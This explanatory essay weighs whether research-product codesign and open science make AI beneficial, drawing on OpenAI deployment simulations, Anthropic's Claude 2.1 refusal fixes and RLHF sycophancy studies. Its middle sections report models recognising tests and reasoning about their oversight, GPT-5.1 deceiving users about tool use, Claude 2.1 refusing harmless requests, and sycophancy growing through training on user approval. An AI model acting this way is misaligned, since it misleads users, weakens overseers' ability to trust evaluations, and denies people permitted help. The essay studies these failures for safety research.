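# Research and Product Codesign and Open Science as Routes to Beneficial AI

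## The two practices and the aims they serve

Research and product codesign means developing AI models and the products built on them together, so that developers can use what they learn from each to improve the other. Open science means publishing methods, results, code, data or models so that outsiders can check the work and build on it. Some AI developers believe that one or both practices will make AI more beneficial to the world. Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded after leaving her post as chief technology officer of OpenAI, presented both together in its founding statement of February 2025.

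### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a learned number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Thinking Machines Lab's first model with downloadable weights has 975 billion of them, of which 41 billion are active at a time, according to the company's announcement, *Inkling* (2026).

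The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect text and other data, remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples. The model typically predicts the next piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but is a poor assistant.

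Fine-tuning turns the base model into something people can use by training it further to change its behaviour or fit it to a task. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples from the field they care about, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, they score the model's outputs and train it to raise the score, called the reward signal. The score may come from people's preferences between answers, or from an automatic check where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics and code. Developers alternate between fine-tuning and testing until the model meets their specification.

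The remaining stages turn a model into a product. Developers combine the model with other parts, such as a chat window, web search and filters that block harmful requests, to form a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around the model GPT-5. Developers then deploy the system, watch how people use it, and correct faults, often by more fine-tuning, which avoids repeating pre-training. Monitoring matters because tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap". In codesign, a lab tries to make the most of this last stage by bringing what it learns from use back into its research.

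Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can do it. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, is a cheaper way to get some of the same abilities. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by state-of-the-art models. Distillation requires a stronger model to copy from, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself, but it can spread abilities even from models whose weights are private.

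### Hosted access and downloadable weights

A developer with a finished model has to decide who may use it and how. Under hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers, and people use it through a chat application or an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them its weights. In each case, the developer can monitor and limit use, fix a fault for everyone at once, or withdraw the model.

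An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Developers can customise such a model without seeing its training data or source code, as Fortune (2026) explained in its report on the release of Inkling. Openness comes in many degrees, and some developers release the training data and source code too. With the weights alone, a hospital can run a model on its own machines and keep patient records on site, and a small company can fine-tune it for a language that large developers neglect. A criminal can also fine-tune away the safeguards without the developer seeing it happen.

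Downloading also limits what a developer can undo. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Chinese model developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Websites that host model files can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still use it. If the developer later finds a flaw and publishes a fix, people who built on the old version may not adopt it.

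A single product can combine the two kinds of access. Thinking Machines Lab's first product, Tinker, is a hosted service where customers fine-tune open-weight models while the company runs the computers, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm.

### The founding statement of February 2025

Murati's company introduced itself in a blog post on 18 February 2025. Goldman (2025), in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup*, counted 29 employees, at least seven of them from OpenAI and the rest from companies including Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, became chief scientist.

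Thinking Machines Lab wrote that scientists' understanding of frontier AI lagged behind its capabilities, and that knowledge of how to train such systems was "concentrated within the top research labs". The company thought this concentration limited public debate about AI and people's ability to use it well. It added that people still found the systems hard to customise to their own needs and values.

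Thinking Machines Lab's claim that knowledge is concentrated has good support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names some developers as highly transparent but finds that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are developed, safeguarded and evaluated. It also acknowledges that companies sometimes need secrecy to protect their intellectual property. The founding statement offered no evidence, however, that this concentration does the damage the company attributed to it.

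The company gave part of its answer under the heading "Science is better when shared". It called scientific progress a collective effort and promised to publish technical blog posts, papers and code frequently. It expected this to benefit the public and improve its own research culture.

Thinking Machines Lab described "research and product co-design" under the heading "Learning by doing". It argued that products let a lab learn through repeated deployment, "keep us grounded in reality" and direct researchers to the problems that matter most, while good research improves the products. Product work was not what drew everyone to the company. Contrary Research quotes a former OpenAI employee on its appeal: "People who like to do research are being forced to do product." If many recruits felt this way, some of them had left a lab where research and product work were in conflict for one that combined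 them on principle.

In the same part of the statement, Thinking Machines Lab made three commitments on safety. It would keep a high safety bar, preventing misuse of its released models while leaving users as much freedom as it could. It would share its best practices and recipes for building safe systems with the industry. It would also speed up outside research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, by releasing code, datasets and model specs, which describe how a developer wants its model to behave. The company based these commitments on its belief that methods for present-day systems, such as monitoring after deployment and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weak points), would yield lessons for more capable systems too.

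In February 2025 the company promised to share posts, papers, code, datasets and specs. The list did not include model weights, though the company released those of Inkling in July 2026. Releasing weights affects how the company can keep its promise to prevent misuse. A developer can continue to prevent misuse of a hosted model for as long as it runs the servers, but most of what it can do for a downloadable model has to happen before release.

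### Four meanings of "beneficial"

People who say a practice leads to beneficial AI often leave "beneficial" vague. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI from companies, governments and other bodies. Beneficence, the principle of doing good, appeared in 41 of them, in terms as broad as "well-being", "peace" and "common good", and the guidelines rarely defined it. The duty to avoid harm appeared in 60. It helps to separate four aims for codesign and open science.

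The first aim is safety, meaning fewer accidents and less misuse. Accidents can happen without anyone intending harm. Tse and colleagues note, for example, that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. The second aim is better scientific understanding, so that more people know, on firmer evidence, how models work and why they fail. The third is usefulness to many people, in their own languages and for the work they do. The fourth is a wide spread of power and choice, which concerns who can build AI, who decides how it behaves, and whether people who dislike one supplier can switch to another.

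Usefulness is easy to confuse with the spread of power, but a single company could give a billion people an excellent free assistant and still make every decision about it. The founding statement touched on all four aims. Its safety commitments address accidents and misuse, and its stated mission, to make AI "more widely understood, customizable and generally capable", covers the other three if customising a model counts as a form of choice.

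Others have drawn similar distinctions. Tse and colleagues group the benefits of open weights under oversight, research, adoption and the diffusion of power. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found that people who speak of democratising AI may mean spreading its use, its development, its profits or its governance, and that these aims can conflict. For instance, a public with a real say over AI might choose to restrict access to some systems, which would leave fewer people able to develop them.

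An example from Seger and colleagues shows how a practice can serve one aim and harm another. If a lab lets anyone use an AI tool for discovering drugs, it spreads choice, since no gatekeeper decides who may look for new medicines. Open access also makes the tool less safe, because people can easily repurpose it to find toxins for chemical weapons. It hardly changes the tool's usefulness, since those with much to gain from using it are mostly pharmaceutical researchers. Seger and colleagues note that a designated user could run the tool under controls and the resulting medicines could still go to everyone who needs them. A lab that cared only about usefulness and safety would probably choose that arrangement, but one that cared mostly about spreading power might not.

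A lab also cannot settle the matter by putting safety above everything else. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), acknowledges that safety is easy when it is the only goal, because a lab can avoid all harm from a system by not building it. But that also gives up the system's benefits.

### Cause and comparison

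Anyone who wants to know whether codesign or open science leads to beneficial AI has to ask, for each claimed success, whether the practice caused the good outcome and what alternative it is being compared with.

The first question is how much of an improvement codesign causes. In a hypothetical example, a lab begins to use what it learns from its product in its research, and over the next year harmful answers fall from 8 to 5 per thousand conversations. A rival that keeps research and product apart has its rate fall from 8 to 6 in the same year, because training methods have improved everywhere. A drop of two per thousand would therefore probably have happened without codesign. That leaves a drop of one per thousand to credit to codesign, or less if the lab also enlarged its safety team that year. Without the rival's figures, the lab could sincerely credit codesign with the whole improvement.

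The choice of alternative can change the verdict just as much. A lab that decides against releasing weights can still offer hosted access, give auditors the full model, or use staged release, widening access in steps that each depend on evidence from the one before. Researchers use the term marginal risk for the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends the idea but cautions that small additions can compound. If ten successive releases each raised some risk by 2 per cent over the level before (again an invented figure), the total would rise by about 22 per cent. Benefits should also be judged by what a release adds. Publishing a method that every serious lab has already worked out adds little to what those labs can do, though it may teach outsiders a good deal.

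Open release also has to be compared with a restriction that would have lasted. Seger and colleagues describe how Google researchers published a technique for imitating artistic styles but withheld the code for fear of misuse. One person reproduced the technique in 11 days and released it. Meta limited the weights of its LLaMA language model to academics and other approved applicants, and someone leaked them within about a week. Restriction may delay access for longer at the frontier, where reproducing a model costs far more, but perhaps not by much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag of advanced open-weight models behind the best closed ones at only several months. For many releases, the realistic alternative is therefore a delay, and the case for restriction depends on what people could do with that time.

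## Research and product codesign and the case for learning from use

Research and product codesign begins when complaints about a product reach the people who train the next model. A company that builds a chat application on a finished model and reads complaints only to improve the application is doing ordinary product work.

The exchange between research and product can start from either side. In her Stanford lecture *RL as a Co-Design of Product and Research*, Nguyen gave examples of both from her work at Anthropic and then OpenAI. Sometimes researchers find that a model can do something new, and designers look for a familiar way for people to use it. When Anthropic's Claude became able to take in whole books at once, the company let people upload files and ask questions about them. Product concerns can also shape training. When OpenAI was preparing o1-preview, a model that reasons at length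 before answering, the team worried that people would be bored waiting for minutes, so it trained the model to show a running stream of its thoughts.

At other times a lab starts with an idea for a product and trains a model to fit it. ChatGPT began in 2022 as a plain chat window. People used it for code and long pieces of writing, which were awkward to work on in chat, so Nguyen's team made Canvas, a shared document that the user and the model can both edit. The team had to teach the model new behaviors, such as when to rewrite the whole document and when to change one passage, and used only synthetic data, or examples that other models generate.

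Nguyen sees the closest link between research and product in reinforcement learning, because the tasks and rewards that researchers choose determine how the product will behave. If a lab wants a model to ask useful follow-up questions without pestering people, someone has to decide what a useful question is before training can reward it.

### One pass through the loop

Codesign is a loop in which the lab releases a model, observes how people use it, diagnoses what goes wrong, writes new tests and training data, and trains the next model. Nguyen's account of Claude 2.1, which Anthropic released in 2023, traces one fault through most of these steps.

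Claude 2.1 refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as a request for a dialogue between two characters planning a heist. Claude 2.0 had done so less often, so the team knew that something between the two versions was to blame. The team sorted the refusals into types, such as declining creative writing, telling users that it could not read a document they had attached, or saying it could not see notes that it had a tool to open. Nguyen compares the diagnosis to debugging software, since different refusals can come from different training data. For instance, examples that teach a model it has no physical body might lead it to refuse to set an alarm even though it has a tool for that.

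For its tests, the team gathered user prompts that the model had refused. It could add machine-written requests that are borderline harmful, and public collections such as WildChat, a set of real conversations that users agreed to share. For training, Nguyen recommends pairs of answers that differ in a single feature, with the better one marked. If the answers also differ in length or tone, the model may learn to prefer a certain length or tone instead.

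Claude 2.1 refused to help draft a science-fiction novel about a surveillance system, but Claude 3, the next generation, would help. This was mainly a gain in usefulness, and Anthropic changed much else between the two models. Nguyen also warned that training a model to be more helpful may overshoot and make it more likely to share harmful information. A lab therefore has to keep testing for harmful answers while it fixes refusals.

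### What sets codesign apart

Iterative deployment, the release of successive systems in steps, concerns how quickly AI reaches the public. A lab can release systems this way to give people and governments time to adjust, yet never change its research based on what it learns from users. Applied scientists usually fit a general method to a particular task without changing the method, but in codesign, problems with the task can lead researchers to revisit the method itself.

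Codesign can most easily turn into engagement optimisation, in which a lab rewards its model during training for raising some measure of use, such as time spent or the share of users who return. In codesign, use supplies evidence, but people decide what counts as a fault. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), which describes work at OpenAI, makes this distinction. Its method looks for conversations in which the user grows more upset, then checks whether the model did something wrong. The user's mood guides the search, but OpenAI does not train the model to improve that mood. The distinction is easy to lose, as OpenAI found in April 2025, when it withdrew a sycophantic version of ChatGPT after giving users' ratings more weight in training.

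### Tinker, Inkling and Fledge-Alpha

Thinking Machines Lab offered Tinker, a fine-tuning service, before it had a model of its own. Tinker's customers adapt models to very different kinds of work, so the company aimed for breadth when it trained Inkling. It wrote that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed, but recommended it as a base for customisation because it handles text, images and audio, reasons efficiently, and could be fine-tuned on Tinker from the day it came out. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) likewise described the company as focused on customisation rather than on beating OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks.

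Customers' needs affected the training. A model that writes code or operates other software runs inside a harness, a program that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands. Customers use many harnesses, so the company randomly varied the tools and their formats during training to keep the model from depending on any one set. The company also changed the product for the new model. Because benchmarks cannot fully convey what a model is like to work with, it added a page to Tinker where developers can chat with Inkling before deciding whether to fine-tune it.

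A company could make all these choices without observing any users. Thinking Machines Lab came closer to the full loop with its next model. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the company tested early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during development, on OpenCode, an AI coding tool. They appeared under the name Fledge-Alpha, which did not identify their maker. The company wanted to see how the model performed on real coding tasks while there was still time to change it.

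Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Small in November 2026 and reports that the model follows instructions better than Inkling, considers changes carefully and checks its work without being told to. A working programmer would notice these qualities, but a test that only checks whether the code runs could miss them. Besides running the Fledge-Alpha trial, the company also improved its synthetic data and added an automated grader that scored how the model approached a problem as well as whether its code passed. It reports only the combined result of these changes. Without a version developed without the trial for comparison, nobody can tell how much Fledge-Alpha contributed. It may have served mainly as a check on work the company would have done anyway.

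### Labs at the edge of the definition

Codesign does not require a public product. A lab whose models are used only by its own employees, mostly to write code, meets the definition if their experience changes the next model and that model changes the tool they work with. OpenAI has public products but also draws on evidence from its employees' use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 120,000 records of employees' work with Codex, the company's coding agent, to forecast how a new model would behave in the same role.

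However, the employees of an AI lab are a poor sample of humanity. They know how models fail, they write clear instructions, and they mostly ask for code. A lab that learned only from them could build an excellent coding tool but learn almost nothing about how its model responds to a frightened teenager.

In June 2024, OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever and two partners started Safe Superintelligence, a company meant to go without products for as long as possible. It called itself a "straight-shot" lab with a single goal and product, a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. It promised its staff that product cycles would not distract them, and said its business model would protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure. Hetzner (2024) noted that the founders had not made clear how they would fund the company in the meantime.

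By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure of the straight shot. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he still saw merit in staying out of the "rat race", where competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs. He also argued that rivals have less capacity for research because they spend much of their computing power on serving customers and much of their researchers' time on product features. Patel replied that OpenAI, by public estimates, spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than the $3 billion Safe Superintelligence had raised in total. When Patel asked whether the straight shot was still the plan, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He now placed more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", and he thought any plan would include gradual release.

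Sutskever's main argument for iterative deployment was that the public needs to learn about powerful AI by seeing it, because essays do not convey what it is like. He expects governments to want to act, and companies to become much more careful, once they see it. Patel argued for codesign, pointing out that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. He saw no reason for AI to be different. Sutskever partly agreed, saying that he imagined a superintelligence learning its jobs through a period of trial and error in the world.

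In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that Safe Superintelligence had $7 billion in funding and might soon unveil a product. The public then had nothing from the company to compare with the models of labs that had learned from use, so its record could not settle the argument over whether such learning is needed.

### The argument for safety

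Patel's comparison leaves four premises unstated. Codesign makes AI safer only if use reveals failures that tests miss, the developer can see those failures, the lessons reach safety research in time to make a difference, and they also apply to stronger systems. If any of these premises is false, the argument fails, although codesign might still make products more useful.

### Use reveals failures that tests miss

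Testers can write prompts only for the failures they think of, but people use products in ways nobody planned. Sheahan had AI models review ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, but the request didn't make clear whether to delete single cells or whole rows. The assistant assumed whole rows and provided no backup, and the user reported losing all their data. In another, the assistant kept promising work that it couldn't do in the background, while the user waited for hours. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's model spec.

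Models can also recognise tests and may behave differently in them. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish test conversations from ordinary use. It classed 98.9 to 100 per cent of the test conversations as tests, depending on the test, and 5.4 per cent of the real ones. They also found that GPT-5.2 reasoned about how people were overseeing it, which they call "metagaming", in 0.12 per cent of real conversations and 62 to 76 per cent of those from two groups of alignment tests. A good score on such a test may therefore reflect how the model behaves when it suspects that people are observing it.

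The clearest example of a new failure in use is what OpenAI calls calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 used its web-browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5 releases they studied. They found that OpenAI could have caught calculator hacking before release by having GPT-5.1 reply to conversations from the previous model's users.

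This example also weakens the case for codesign. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had OpenAI's models reply to conversations from WildChat, which researchers collected in 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in these replies at a rate similar to its rate in real use. Since WildChat is public, a lab with no product could have found the fault. Someone had to offer people a chatbot to produce WildChat, but it did not have to be the lab training the new model.

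Ordinary use is also a poor way to find rare disasters, because it reveals them only after they have happened. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of one million has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing it. If the service handled 100 million conversations a day (an invented figure), about ten people a day would still encounter the failure.

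### The developer can see the failures

Large labs have far more conversations than their staff could read, so they depend on AI to read them. Sheahan compared three generations of OpenAI models as judges. Each generation, from o1 to o3 to GPT-5, was better than the last at finding real faults without raising false alarms, and the newer models' severity ratings were closer to those of human experts. Sheahan concluded that o1, then about a year old, had not been capable enough for the job. The judges also found some faults that users appeared to have missed.

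Labs try to protect privacy as they do this. For the study by Williams and colleagues, OpenAI automatically removed account identifiers and personal details before the analysis, and the researchers reported only totals and comparisons. Anthropic monitors conversations in its consumer application with a privacy-preserving system called Clio. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that Clio does not cover the business traffic that reaches Claude through the API.

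The gaps are large elsewhere too. Williams and colleagues' study of ChatGPT excluded people who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve models, as well as temporary chats, enterprise accounts, API traffic, Codex and every conversation with an attached file. API customers build their own products, which Strauss and colleagues warn may lack many of the safeguards in the developer's application. A developer may therefore have the least information about the uses it has least control over. Once it releases a model's weights, it cannot see how people use the copies they run themselves.

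A developer also sees only the conversation. It can read a user's question about a medicine and the model's answer, but it usually won't learn whether the user took the medicine or what happened next. Slow effects, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, may not show in any single exchange. The case for learning from use is strongest for faults that immediately annoy people using the developer's own application.

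### The lessons reach safety research in time

OpenAI's deployment simulation is an attempt to apply lessons from one model to the next before release. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A GPT-5 model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tools. The share of replies with each fault was the forecast of how often it would occur after release. Once the model was released, the researchers ran the same graders on real conversations and compared the results with the forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

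The forecasts were informative but rough. OpenAI's older test used prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods applied to 13 cases in which a fault became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the older test in 7. Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but occurred at a rate of 35.2, or 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, and estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences. Engineers can probably reduce them.

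They had also registered a prediction that the simulation would beat the simplest forecast, which was that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The results did not support this prediction. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but not on average, partly because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many of them. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation was closer in 8. The method adds little when rates are stable, but it is worth having because a lab most needs warning when they are about to change.

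The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but they had updated the method after the model's release, so the study does not quite establish what OpenAI would have known on release day. OpenAI has since started using deployment simulation in its safety reviews before release, so lessons from use there reach the people who assess the next model.

The published record across the industry looks worse. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of a language model, they classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly focused on pre-release work, such as alignment and testing. Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for terms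 linked to high-risk uses and effects, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. The terms appeared in only 4 per cent of the companies' papers on generative AI and 6 per cent of the universities'. After adjustment for shared authorship, about six company papers dealt with behavioural risks such as persuasion and sycophancy. None covered addiction or people's relationships with chatbots.

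If codesign helped safety research as promised, the companies with the most users should have led the study of what happens when people use AI. But Strauss and colleagues cite the merging of research and product teams as a sign that commercial aims are displacing wider concerns. They also argue that companies have good reason to keep quiet about findings that could hurt sales or help someone sue them.

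The study's keyword search misses papers that use other words, and its sample leaves out system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models. The companies' share is also only slightly below that of universities, which had no products to learn from. Above all, a lab can act on a lesson without publishing it. The study is therefore good evidence that lessons from deployment seldom reached public research before March 2025, but much weaker evidence about what reached the companies' own safety teams.

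Outsiders are poorly placed to fill this gap because companies hold the usage logs, incident reports and internal measurements. Strauss and colleagues write that independent researchers have to rely on incidents that reach the press, chat data that is old or heavily aggregated, and their own tests of public models. They propose tiered access, in which verified academics would get limited samples of deployment data and accredited auditors would get more. The law would protect companies that share data and researchers who investigate.

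Public conversations can replace some of the missing data. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on WildChat's public conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data. But Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. As more people use agents, outsiders will see less of what matters unless somebody collects and publishes newer data.

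### The lessons carry over to stronger systems

Thinking Machines Lab's founding statement assumed that methods for present systems would yield lessons for more capable ones. There is some support for this between nearby model versions, since conversations with GPT-5.2's users helped to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues also made progress on coding agents, which may take hundreds of actions that depend on outside files and services. They had a language model imitate the tools' responses and gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. Another model was then used to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. It picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6 per cent when the imitating model had none of this help.

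A comparison across labs may support the bolder claim that ordinary faults predict dangerous ones. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four labs reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses invented scenarios to draw out behaviour such as deception and resistance to oversight. The two rankings of these 11 models were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Models that behave well in everyday chats may also behave well when the stakes are high. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall scores may depend largely on common faults, such as making things up or refusing the wrong requests, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about dangerous behaviour. They are uncertain which explanation is right.

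More capable systems may also fail in ways that earlier systems never did, even on a small scale. Old conversations contain only what people thought worth asking an old model. A model that can run a company's accounts, for example, will have chances to do damage that no chat from 2025 contains. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in capabilities. Their graders also rely on a model's written reasoning to detect deception, and future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intent.

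Patel's comparison with aircraft does not hold here. Investigators can learn from a crash because the wreckage is reliable evidence and the next aeroplane obeys the same physics. A model that can recognise nearly every standard test is harder to investigate because it could behave differently when tested. Learning from use is probably a good guide to the next version of a model, but a much less reliable one to a system several steps beyond.

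### Harm that cannot be undone, and consent

Correcting faults after they appear works only if the damage can be repaired. Anthropic could retrain a model that refused too often, and the people it annoyed lost little. OpenAI can train a model to ask before it deletes rows of data, but that will not restore what a user has already lost. Strauss and colleagues cite lawsuits claiming that Character.ai's chatbots encouraged self-harm among teenagers. A lab can learn from such a case, but too late to help the people involved.

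Simulation partly answers this objection, because the new model replies to old conversations and no user receives the replies. Coding agents are tested with simulated tools for the same reason, since an unreleased model with access to live systems could leak sensitive information or make damaging changes during the evaluation. But simulation helps only with failures that old conversations can provoke, and Williams and colleagues call for other kinds of testing to cover rare, severe risks. A lab that practises codesign still has to decide in advance which harms it will not wait to observe, and hold back a system that might cause them.

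Users can also object that they never agreed to be test subjects. OpenAI's studies drew on people whose settings let the company use their conversations to improve its models, and WildChat's contributors explicitly agreed to the release of their conversations in return for free access. Both groups consented to the use of their data, but that is different from consenting to try a model whose faults the developer expects to discover by releasing it.

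The product also affects people who don't use it and so have no settings to change. Sheahan describes one conversation in which the assistant gave a user step-by-step help with making a girl cry, and another in which it polished a message that pressed someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams.

Labs could label early versions clearly and give them only to people who choose them. A coder who picks a model with "Alpha" in its name has some warning that it is unfinished. But volunteers differ from everyone else, much as a lab's employees do, so a lab that asks for fuller consent will learn less about the people who decline. A lab with no product still faces the problem when it first releases one. If Safe Superintelligence had kept strictly to its original plan, its first users would have been trying out a far more powerful system, and its developers would not have seen how the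 public used weaker ones.

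## How product signals and revenue can mislead research

Codesign relies on users to show researchers what needs fixing. Critics argue that users are an unreliable guide, because people often give high ratings to answers that don't help them, and training on those ratings makes such answers more common. They also argue that a lab that depends on product revenue will rush safety work before a launch and avoid research that could hurt sales.

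### What people approve of

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 leading models with advice from people. The test questions included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the writers of these posts to be at fault, but the models sided with the writers in 51 per cent of cases on average.

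They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Some talked to a sycophantic version, which endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial systems do, and the rest talked to one that was not sycophantic. The first group rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right than the second group did, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, thought its answers were better and were more willing to use it again. In a preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) put the difference in rated quality at 9 per cent. The experiment measured intentions after a single conversation, so nobody knows whether the participants later apologised.

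In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. Neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling people that an AI had written the reply weakened the effect of sycophancy. A lab therefore probably can't solve the problem by making its model sound less warm.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Anthropic, found similar evidence in more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The study used AI to flag three kinds of conversation: those that could leave the user with false beliefs, those in which the user handed moral judgements over to the model, and those in which the user handed over important personal decisions. Users gave all three a thumbs up more often than average.

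Severe cases are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe problem, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000. The ratings also cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated better answers. Someone who asks for help with a message to an estranged sister may rate the conversation highly simply because they are grateful for the help.

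### How training enlarges a small preference

A modest preference for flattery among users can become a strong habit in a model. In reinforcement learning, a lab usually combines the reward signal with a penalty for drifting too far from the old model. If the training works perfectly, the result follows a standard formula:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so after multiplying, we rescale the probabilities to add up to one. exp is the exponential function, which grows very quickly. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a large β keeps the model close to its old behaviour, while a small β lets it change more to increase the reward.

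Suppose a model flatters in 10 per cent of its answers and is accurate in the rest. Flattery earns an approval reward of 0.7, accuracy earns 0.6, and β is 0.05 (all figures are invented). The difference in reward divided by β is 2, so training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(2), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 1:9 to 7.4:9, which makes flattery's share of answers about 45 per cent. The share would be about 86 per cent if β were 0.025.

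Users in this example like flattery only slightly more than accuracy, yet flattery more than quadruples while average approval rises only from 0.61 to about 0.65. A lab that tracked only approval might welcome the small improvement and would miss the increase in flattery.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when this happens. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's preferences between answers to train a reward model, which then scores new answers. The paper proves that training makes a model agree more often with users who hold a false belief if the average of exp(reward / β) is higher for answers that agree than for answers that correct the user, where a smaller β means stronger training. When training is weak, the result depends on whether agreeing answers have the higher average reward. When training is strong, a few agreeing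 answers with very high rewards can be enough, even if corrections score better on average.

The effect of training also depends on how often the model flatters users at the start. If flattery began at 1 per cent in the invented example, the same training would raise it to only about 7 per cent. A model that already assigns high probability to the correct answer, whatever the user believes, has little sycophancy for training to amplify.

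Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user. They took factual questions and added a user who suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

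They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Sycophancy rose where the reward favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction. RLHF can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the reward.

A lab can run into this problem even if it never trains on ratings, because picking the best-scoring answer has much the same effect as training. If it builds several candidate models and releases the one users like best, it selects for whatever users like, including flattery.

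### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of product signals misleading a lab. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

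The update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the model's memory of past chats and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases memory made the sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

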